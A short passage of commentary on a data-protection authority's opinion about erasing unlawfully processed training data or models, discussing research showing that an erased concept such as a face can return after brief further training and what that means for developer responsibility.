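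When a developer has processed data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the training data or, in some cases, the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion leaves these decisions to national authorities, which must consider what is proportionate.

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether a developer must erase a concept permanently, or whether responsibility passes to a user who accidentally restores it through further training. For personal data, the Board's criterion suggests that the answer depends on how likely such training is. If a developer publishes a model for others to adapt, and 20 steps of ordinary training can restore an erased face, it would be hard to argue that nobody was reasonably likely to do such training.
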